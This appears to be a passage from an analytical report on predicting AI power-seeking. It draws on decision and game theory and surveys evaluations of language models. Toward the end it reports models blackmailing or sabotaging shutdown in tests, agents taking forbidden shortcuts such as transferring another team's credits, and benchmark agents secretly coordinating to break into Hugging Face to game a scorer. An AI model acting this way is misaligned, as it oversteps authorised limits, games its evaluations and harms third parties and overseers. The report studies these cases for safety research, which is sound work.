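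Even so, an easily satisfied agent may want power to make sure of what it has. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be surer that it has succeeded. Suppose the machine is already 99.99 per cent certain that it has made the paperclip, and taking over would make it completely certain. The gain is only one in ten thousand, so the machine will attempt a takeover only if the risk of losing the paperclip in the attempt is smaller than that. The example therefore depends on takeover being almost perfectly safe for the machine.

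A modest decision rule is different from a modest goal. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that agents might "satisfice", which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that such a machine would be safe, because building a powerful agent to do its job would also be good enough. If the standard is an expected utility of 0.9, a quiet plan worth 0.95 and a takeover worth 0.99 both pass. The rule gives the agent no reason to prefer either plan, so the forecaster needs to know how the agent searches for plans and which it is likely to find first.

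A maximiser that is satisfied with 1 per cent of all resources has a reason to prefer the quiet plan as long as its share is safe. Suppose instead that it has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything if it does nothing. If keeping its share is worth 1 to it and losing everything is worth 0, doing nothing is worth 0.8. Suppose also that seizing all the resources would make its share secure, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It will then try to seize them whenever its chance of success is above 80 per cent, even though it wants the other 99 per cent only to protect its own share.

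## How do other agents change the prediction?

An agent may try to seize everything because it might otherwise lose its own share. In the report so far, the danger of such a loss has been a chance event with a fixed probability. If the danger comes from another agent, its probability depends on what that second agent wants and what it expects the first to do. The forecaster must then consider two sets of unknown goals, and the two agents are also trying to forecast each other.

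### When does one agent's power cost another?

An agent has more power, in the sense used so far, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. One agent can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any order with certainty.

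The friends can all have this power only because each would defer to the others. If one friend can get anchovies whatever the others do, none of the others can prevent anchovies. Tarsney therefore thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous, and an agent that seeks power will to some extent try to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when disempowering others is a convergent goal.

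The prediction depends partly on whether the agents care about the same things. Suppose two neighbours each paint their own garden wall in one of three colours. If each cares only about their own wall, both can have their favourite colour, and neither gains by controlling the other's wall. But suppose each cares about both walls, and a forecaster treats their utilities for the nine colour combinations as unrelated. Then there is only a one in three chance that the second neighbour will choose the colour the first would have chosen for that wall, so the first has a two in three chance of gaining from control over both walls, even without any ill will towards the second.

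A forecaster who treats all utilities as unrelated has already assumed a good deal of conflict. Agents can also conflict when they don't care about each other's results. A stamp collector and someone who wants to save whales don't disagree about stamps or whales, but both could use the same money.

### Guessing at each other's goals

Suppose two players must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to acquire weapons. The table gives one player's utility, and the other's is the same with the roles swapped.

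| | Other refrains | Other acquires |
|---|---|---|
| Player refrains | 3 | 0 |
| Player acquires | 2 | 1 |

Both players like mutual restraint best. But a player who thinks the other will acquire weapons with probability *q* expects a payoff of 3(1 − *q*) from refraining and 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*, from acquiring them, so acquiring is better when *q* is above 1/2. If both expect restraint, both refrain, and if both expect weapons, both acquire them. A forecaster who knows both utility functions exactly can't tell which will happen unless she also knows what the players expect.

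Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If acquiring weapons alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each player would do better to acquire weapons whatever the other did. The forecaster could then ignore what each player expects the other to do.

Usually the players don't know each other's utilities either. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, explained why this had slowed progress in game theory. The first player's choice depends on what it thinks the second wants, on what it thinks the second thinks the first wants, and so on without end.

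Harsanyi solved this by imagining that the game starts with a lottery that gives each player a utility function and some information about the other player. Each player sees only its own result, but both know the probabilities in the lottery. This replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs with a single probability distribution. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Part II (1968) shows that an equilibrium of the game with the lottery is also an equilibrium of the original game. The method is simplest when both players' beliefs can come from the same distribution, a condition that Part III (1968) examines.

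Harsanyi's lottery resembles the distribution from which a forecaster draws a random agent's goals, except that the players use it too. Each player's choice depends partly on how that player thinks the other's goals are distributed.

### How a small fear spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, use this method to study players who almost certainly prefer mutual restraint. In their model, acquiring weapons has a cost, having them when the other player doesn't brings an advantage, and being the only one without them brings a loss. The game in the table is the case where the cost is 2, the advantage is 1 and the loss is 3, with 3 added to every payoff. Each player knows its own cost but not the other's. If it thinks the other will acquire weapons with probability *p*, it will acquire them too when

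cost < *p* × loss + (1 − *p*) × advantage.

Suppose the loss is still 3 but the advantage is only 0.1, and each player's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.5. Only the 4 per cent of players with a cost below 0.1 want weapons even if the other player has none. But every player knows the other might be one of these. With *p* at 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.04 × 3 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.216, so players with costs up to 0.216 will acquire weapons as well.

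This raises *p* to 9 per cent, which gives players with slightly higher costs a reason to acquire weapons. As the reasoning continues, *p* rises to 14, 20, 28, 36, 46, 57, 70, 85 and finally 100 per cent. Both players are then certain to acquire weapons, although each was 96 per cent likely to prefer that neither did.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens, however small the advantage, if the costs meet their "multiplier condition". For every possible cost *c*, the share of players with costs below *c* must be at least *c* divided by the loss. There are then always enough players with slightly lower costs to frighten the next ones into arming. If 4 per cent of players had costs below 0.1 and practically all the rest had costs above 1.5, nobody else would be close enough to the threshold to join in, and the process would stop at 4 per cent. It would then be an equilibrium for everyone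 else to hold back, although it would still be one for everyone to arm.

The chain also breaks if both players know one player's cost and that cost is high enough. The other player then has no reason to fear an aggressive opponent, and the high-cost player knows this.

A forecaster can therefore predict that both players will acquire weapons without knowing either's goals, but she has to know how costs are distributed and how far the players reason. In this example, the players with the highest costs acquire weapons only after ten rounds of reasoning about each other. If everyone stopped after three, only 20 per cent would acquire them. The rarer the aggressive players are, the more rounds it takes. With an advantage of 0.001, only one player in 2,500 wants weapons whatever the other player does, and everyone acquires them only after 34 rounds. I doubt many governments reason that far, but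 they may not need to if they expect the worst.

### What talking changes

Suppose the players can first send each other non-binding messages. This may not help, because each player wants the other to refrain and so has a reason to say whatever makes that more likely. Baliga and Sjöström show that if players with costs below some level said "hawk" and the others said "dove", everyone would still acquire weapons.

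They find a more complicated equilibrium that works. The players with the lowest costs say "dove" and acquire weapons anyway. Those with slightly higher costs say "hawk". All the others say "dove" and refrain if the other player also says "dove". If both players say "hawk", both refrain, and if their messages differ, both acquire weapons.

Two self-declared hawks leave each other alone because the players who say "hawk" are the ones in the middle, who mostly want to do the same as their opponent. Saying "hawk" always lets them tell what that will be. The most aggressive players will acquire weapons whatever happens, so they only want the other side to be unarmed, and saying "dove" gives them the best chance of that. Because the players in the middle no longer say "dove", the sincere doves face fewer dangerous opponents when they hear that message, and this stops fear from spreading.

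In the example with an advantage of 0.1, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives 21 per cent insincere doves, 13 per cent hawks and 66 per cent sincere doves. Neither player acquires weapons in 46 per cent of cases, only one does in 28 per cent, and both do in the rest. With an advantage of 0.001, the chance that neither player acquires weapons rises to about 90 per cent. Without the messages, that chance is zero at either advantage.

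Sincere doves sometimes end up facing an armed opponent. Baliga and Sjöström show that this happens in every equilibrium where talking prevents an otherwise certain arms race, because the most aggressive players would never reveal themselves. Their historical example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one and didn't intend to keep to it.

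The forecaster can't assume that talking will help, either. In another equilibrium, the players ignore the messages and all acquire weapons. In a third, they avoid an arms race only about half the time, however rare the aggressive players are. In a prisoner's dilemma, this kind of talk doesn't help, because each player would acquire weapons even if it were sure the other wouldn't.

### Measuring power when others are present

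*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) is an attempt to extend POWER, which measures how well an agent can do on average across many possible goals, to several agents. It defines a player's power as the reward the player could expect from its best action given the others' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

He applies this to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one can gain only at another's expense. The players' power adds up to at least this total, and equals it if and only if they are in equilibrium.

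In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the two players' rewards always add up to 1 if a win is worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. If both players always choose rock, each could exploit the other's mistake by switching to paper, so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever it does, so the total falls to 1. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at pursuing their goals, which might explain why they would start to fight over resources only once they were sufficiently advanced.

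But a constant-sum game assumes complete conflict. In the weapons game above, mutual restraint gives each player a power of 3, and mutual acquisition gives each a power of 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the sum can be 6 or 2 even when neither player makes a mistake.

Stavrianos also suspects that if all the players have identical rewards, their total power will be as high as possible, but this isn't true of every equilibrium. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they meet at the better of two cinemas, 0.5 if they meet at the worse one and 0 if they miss each other. If both are going to the worse one, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a power of only 0.5.

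Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, measured POWER in a simulated 31-cell maze with two agents. One agent, H, represents a human, and the other, A, represents a powerful machine. Their rewards are unrelated. H first learns the best behaviour for each of many reward functions, as if its environment were fixed. Harris and Suo then freeze H's behaviour while A learns the best response to it.

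At first the agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. Positions that gave one agent more POWER still tended to give the other less. For short-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.1, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54. Harris and Suo call this being "instrumentally misaligned by default".

H does worse when A has more options because A is harder to predict, which need not involve a struggle for power. The agents' rewards depend on where both of them are, like those of the neighbours who care about each other's walls. Suppose H must choose between two cells, and its rewards for each combination of positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If H knows where A will be, it can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 0.67. If A is equally likely to go to either of two cells, each of H's choices is worth the average of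 two rewards, and the better choice is worth only 0.62 on average. If H cared only about its own position, A's options wouldn't affect it.

Harris and Suo then stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. For short-sighted agents the correlation weakened to −0.45, because both lost options when they were next to each other. For far-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.99, it strengthened from −0.32 to −0.45. A now had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap H in a dead end. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly at a discount rate somewhere above 0.9.

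Trapping H is closer to what people usually mean by disempowerment. It shows that an agent can benefit from restricting another even if their goals are unrelated. But this was only one maze, and H couldn't adapt its behaviour to A. A real opponent would try to stay out of the dead end, or might offer A something in exchange for being let out.

### Bargaining, trade and force

Agents with conflicting goals can often do better by making a deal than by fighting. Suppose two agents want the same 100 units of a resource. A fight would destroy 20 units, and each agent has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. If utility is proportional to resources, fighting is worth 40 units to each of them, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

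*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) connects this to the Coase theorem, according to which rational agents who negotiate freely will reach the outcome with the largest total benefit. The theorem seems to rule out wars, since they usually destroy something, but it assumes, among other things, that the agents have complete information and can compensate each other without restriction.

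If each agent in the example thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 units from a fight, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. Division also fails if one agent needs 80 units to achieve its goal and has no use for fewer, because the other won't accept less than 40. In that case they could toss a coin for the whole 100, which would give each the same chance as a fight without destroying anything. But the loser would then have nothing, and would do better to fight unless something forced it to keep the agreement.

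Trade gives an agent a reason to leave others with some power. An agent that can trade with a neighbour, and is free to refuse, can still do everything it could do without the neighbour, as long as the neighbour is no threat. Suppose the trade is worth 1 unit a year, and the agent could instead seize 10 units from the neighbour, losing 4 in the process and ending the trade. Seizing would gain it 6 units overall, so an agent that values all years equally should keep trading if it expects to do so for more than six years. If it learns to make the neighbour's goods itself just as efficiently, the trade is worth nothing and seizing the 10 units becomes the better choice.

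These calculations leave out any concern the agent has for the others. Thorstad describes two ways a machine's goals could be wrong enough for it to disempower people. In "catastrophic underweighting", it cares much too little about people being disempowered. In "rapid swamping", it wants something else so much that what it could realistically gain outweighs its concern for them. For example, a machine whose aversion to disempowering people is worth 0.5 won't do it to gain 0.2 more than its best deal with them. It will if the aversion is only 0.1 (underweighting) or if the gain is 0.7 (swamping).

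Thorstad doubts that designers will build machines that go wrong to either degree. Partly to support this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model could recognise the moral objection, but much weaker evidence of how a machine would weigh that objection if it really had the choice.

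## What do choices reveal about an agent's goals?

So far the forecaster has used the goals an agent might have to work out what it would probably do. She can also infer an agent's goals from its past choices and use them to predict its next one. But she learns the least about its goals from the choices that are easiest to predict, because an agent with almost any goal would make them.

Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent values power for its own sake. An agent like that always takes a resource when someone offers it one. Agents with other goals take it 90 per cent of the time, because it is useful to them. If the agent takes the resource, the probability that it values power for its own sake is now

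0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 1.1 per cent.

The denominator is the probability that an agent of either kind takes the resource, and the numerator is the part of that probability that comes from agents that value power for its own sake. The forecaster would have learned much more from a refusal, which would have ruled out an agent of that kind, but the chance of a refusal was less than 10 per cent.

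Watching the agent choose again may not reveal more about its goal. If agents with other goals refuse the resource at random one time in ten, ten acceptances in a row raise the probability that this agent has the goal in question to 2.8 per cent. But if nine in ten of those other agents always have a use for the resource and the rest never do, the first acceptance rules out those that never do, and later acceptances add no information.

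When one position extends another in every direction, every agent with a preference among the outcomes chooses the larger position, so the forecaster learns nothing about which preference the agent has. She learns something when one position merely includes another. If *P* offers only *a*, *Q* offers *a* or *b*, agents are equally likely to prefer either outcome, and indifferent agents toss a coin, then an agent that chooses *P* certainly prefers *a*, while one that chooses *Q* prefers *b* with probability 2/3.

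To find out what the agent wants, the forecaster should look for a situation in which the candidate goals would lead to different choices. Suppose the agent finishes its task and can then give the resource back. An agent that values power for its own sake would keep it. If only 2 per cent of agents without that goal would keep it, and this agent does, the probability that it values power for its own sake rises from 1.1 to 36 per cent. If 30 per cent of them would keep it, perhaps because they expect another task, the probability rises only to 3.6 per cent. The same problem arises if the agent gives up part of its task to get something that doesn't help with the task. The forecaster can conclude that the agent values power for its own sake only if she can rule out other uses it might have for what it gained.

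### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives every state a reward of zero, because it makes every policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the functions. One criterion is to choose the function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but an agent that only slightly preferred what it chose would appear to have a strong preference.

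Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish several reasons why the answer isn't unique. One is that the zero and unit of the rewards are arbitrary, which is harmless. The forecaster can reduce other ambiguities by watching the agent in more situations. Suppose she sets *u*(*a*) = 1 for the best of three outcomes and *u*(*c*) = 0 for the worst. If the agent takes the middle outcome, *b*, rather than an even gamble between *a* and *c*, then *u*(*b*) is at least 0.5. If it then gives up *b* for an 80 per cent chance of *a* and a 20 per cent chance of *c*, *u*(*b*) is at most 0.8. She can narrow the range as far as she likes by varying the odds.

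All this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. To prove it, they take a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the behaviour in question.

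A passer-by who takes twenty pounds rather than ten may want money and be good at getting it. He may equally want to be poor and be perfectly bad at it, or want nothing and take larger notes out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two. Once you have described someone's behaviour, it takes only a few more words to add that he wants nothing and just behaves that way, or that he wants to behave in exactly that way. A believable account of what he wants and where his reasoning goes wrong takes longer. Any such account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which he wants the opposite and makes the opposite mistakes.

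They grant that one could deliberately choose a description language that favours the sensible account, but conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that she can't get these from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

The result is a bigger problem for someone who wants to help an agent than for someone who wants to predict it. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent does in every situation and is trying to find out what would be good for it. If she adopts the mirror image of its real goals, she will harm it, even though the mirror image predicts the same behaviour. A forecaster, by contrast, has seen the agent in only some situations. The explanation "He takes larger notes out of habit" fits what she has seen, but she can't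 use it to predict what he will do when offered an opera ticket. For that, she has to assume that some of his wants and ways of reasoning carry over from one situation to the next.

### Which ambiguities matter?

A forecaster who can't identify the agent's goals may still be able to predict its choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for this. Data are sufficient to answer a question, such as what the agent will choose, if every reward function that would have produced the data leads to the same answer.

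An agent's past choices can help an observer predict whether it will choose a veto or a boost. With three outcomes, the agent prefers the veto if its middle outcome has a utility above 1/3, and the boost if the utility is below 1/3. Knowing how the agent ranks the outcomes doesn't help, because every ranking is compatible with both choices. But suppose the observer has seen the agent take its middle outcome for certain rather than a gamble with a 1/3 chance of its best outcome and a 2/3 chance of its worst. The middle outcome must then have a utility of at least 1/3, so, ties aside, the agent will choose the veto. The observer can predict this without knowing whether the utility is 0.4 or 0.9.

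Some ambiguities never affect what an agent does. Skalse and colleagues discuss potential shaping, a way of altering rewards that leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Suppose an agent's discount rate is 0.9. It gets an extra reward of 0.9 for acquiring a resource, loses 0.1 at each later step while it holds the resource, and loses 1 when it gives the resource up. The discounted total of these changes is zero however long it keeps the resource. If it gives the resource up one step after acquiring it, the total is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

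This agent is rewarded for acquiring the resource itself, but it behaves exactly like an agent that wants the resource only as a means. Observing its choices could not reveal the difference, and we don't need to know the difference to predict them. An agent that received the 0.9 without a later deduction would behave differently, because it would acquire resources it had no use for.

### Measuring goal-directedness

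Before asking which goal an agent has, the forecaster may want to know whether it makes sense to think of it as having one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure is how much better you can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by supposing that it acts at random. For a single decision among *n* options, the measure is

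MEG = max over β of E[log *p*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)].

Here *d* is what the system does in situation *s*, and E averages over what it actually does. The prediction *p* makes each option's probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β is how reliably the system pursues the goal. When β is zero, *p* gives every option the same probability, and as β grows, the predicted probability of the best option approaches 1. MacDermott and colleagues use whichever β gives the best predictions, so that an agent that pursues a goal unreliably can still count as having one. For several decisions, they add up the terms.

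In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's choice is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

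The score also measures how quickly evidence builds up. Ten moves by the mouse that scores 0.19 typically multiply the odds that it is after the cheese, rather than moving at random, by about seven. For the mouse that scores 0.69, the factor is 1,024.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure isn't accidental, and they note that a minus sign could be added to the score to mark it. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese, which is on the left only half the time, but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. It might want to be there, or it might be unable to turn right.

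When MacDermott and colleagues don't know what a system's goal might be, they search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. The result depends on the class. If it includes functions that reward actions themselves, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for goal-directedness, like the creature whose utility function rewarded its own twitching. One remedy is to allow only utility functions that depend on something specific, such as who gets the cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or by looking for goals inside the system.

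Even with a sensible class, the measure can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same choices. An agent that always takes an offered resource scores 0.69 for the goal of having power, and it scores the same for collecting stamps or saving whales if the resource is useful for those.

### Testing language models

Unlike the forecaster, people who test AI systems for instrumental goals can tell the system what goal to pursue. They then watch whether it pursues means nobody asked for, such as more access or protection from shutdown. If it does, it may have judged that those means would help, but it may also have misunderstood its instructions or imitated the machines in stories it was trained on.

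*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3 at different stages of training, uses prompts that state the goal outright. In one, the model is asked to help organise a climate conference, with the "primary goal" of having the greatest positive impact on climate action. In another, it is put in charge of three people for five days and told to maximise productivity. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows an intermediate goal that nobody requested. These prompts leave little doubt about the assigned goal, but calling a goal "primary" or "ultimate" may amount to an instruction to put everything else second, so a high score might only show that the model followed instructions.

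Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models from several companies in fictional corporate settings where something blocked their goals. In some versions, the models faced replacement. According to the extracts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

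It is harder to say whether imitation could explain the results. A model given a story in which a machine learns it will be replaced, and can prevent it, may just continue the story in the obvious way. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *Instrumental Choices* that the models' behaviour in these experiments also varied with the evidence they had about whether they were being tested. Their related criticism of more direct tests, including the InstrumentalEval benchmark of Yufei He and colleagues (2025), is that these often cover one kind of behaviour or put the model under some special pressure. They also cite a case in which models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged their own shutdown, and a later analysis traced much of this to instructions that left it unclear what the experimenters wanted.

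In Azarm, Wei and Nambiar's *SysAdmin* (2026), the model plays a system administrator on an isolated Linux machine and works through ten routine tasks in a row. It already has the access it needs for each task, though more power might seem useful. For instance, when asked to create a read-only account, it might also give itself extra privileges. Azarm and colleagues counted anything beyond what the task required as power-seeking.

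They tested seven models on 2,800 tasks in four conditions, some of which included a threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests. They corrected the results against human judgments because their automated judges tended to flag power-seeking where there was none. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across the models. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges caught every case, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the low rates.

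But the rates are weaker evidence of what the models would do for a larger gain. If a task can be finished without extra access, even a single-minded maximiser has little reason to seek it. And if a model did seek extra access, that would not show that it valued power for its own sake, because it might have wanted a margin of safety for later tasks or misjudged what it needed.

### Changing one thing at a time

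Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues come closest to separating the explanations. They built seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. They varied the circumstances in eight ways and ran each of ten models three times on every combination of task and variant, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows six of the eight variants. Some of its counts are calculated from the differences between variants that the paper reports.

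| Shortcut | Official route | Runs with shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, useful, task described as critical | Open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Vague policy, useful | Open | 14 (6.7%) |
| Permitted, useful | Open | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted, useless | Open | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, needed for success | Blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The most revealing comparison is between the two variants that permitted the shortcut. An agent that wanted other people's credits for their own sake would take them whether or not they helped with the task. The models almost stopped taking credits when doing so was useless, which suggests that they had taken them as a means of completing the task. Ambiguous instructions can't explain the difference, because both variants gave the same permission.

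Describing the task as critical had no effect, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The models completed nearly 99 per cent of the tasks when the official route was open, so they didn't need a shortcut, however much success mattered. Raising the stakes when the official route is blocked would be a better test, but none of the eight variants does this.

The blocked route is also the clearest test of whether the models would do anything to reach the goal they had been set. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would take the shortcut every time, if it could find it and make it work. The models took it in fewer than one run in five. In one of those runs, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. We can infer that GPT-5.5 gave some weight to the rule, or to something that went with following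 it, which we could not have learned from seeing it succeed on an open route.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. (With 168 runs each, their true rates could still be as high as about 2 per cent.) A forecaster who knew which model she was dealing with would therefore do much better than one who assumed the same rate for all of them. The models' choices also depended on their circumstances. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked variant with the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the models took them in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4, and so did giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

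In 69 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model had opened the relevant policy before it took the shortcut, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. This looks more like a failed attempt to do the job properly than a scheme against the user. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that they recorded behaviour, not underlying goals, and that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. A model that breaks a rule to finish its task has used a means to one goal. To show convergence, someone would have to find agents with very different final goals choosing the same means.

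### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

A real incident in July 2026 gave investigators far more evidence than any of these tests. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark, where each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish why. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

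Stolen credentials and access to a company's servers are useful for nearly anything, so an observer who saw only the break-in could infer little about the agents' motives, just like a forecaster who sees an agent accept a resource. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The table gives the reasons METR found for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and most agents had more than one.

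| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30, though METR says the two were often hard to tell apart. It also warns that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the reasons and that nobody had time to check the sorting closely. The same model was running about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The figures are probably good enough to show that interest in the scorer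 was widespread, but not to show how many agents had it as their main motive.

The agents' beliefs mattered as much as their goals. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have passed, but they thought these were worthless because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. An observer who knew the real scoring rules and assumed that the agents did too would have concluded that they wanted something more than a passing score. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an observer who misjudges what an agent believes about its situation can watch everything it does and still get its goal wrong.

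The agents' instructions clearly restricted them to one flaw, and in their reasoning they often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so misunderstood instructions don't explain the attack. But once the agents were in contact, they also sent each other requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate how far this explained their behaviour.

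Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. This suggests that they cared about more than their own scores, but not necessarily by much, because several of them believed that they could no longer pass anyway. Those agents had little to lose by helping, so an agent with only a slight wish to help would have done the same. One of them agreed to end its run with a large budget left, after reasoning that its chance of passing might already be close to zero.

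The rare refusals are more informative. One agent considered using an account that wasn't its own to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It asked the other agents first, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a real person. An agent that cared only about beating the scorer would have had no reason to raise that objection, unless it thought the email would fail or expose the group. Yet the group went on breaking into Hugging Face's computers, so it objected to only some means.

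METR's account would be easier to test if we knew what the agents did with their access once it stopped being useful. One of the leading agents seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection between it and the software they had to break into. An agent that wanted the access only as a means to an end would behave this way, but the leading agent's transcript ends soon afterwards. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Few of them had to choose between keeping the access and giving it up.
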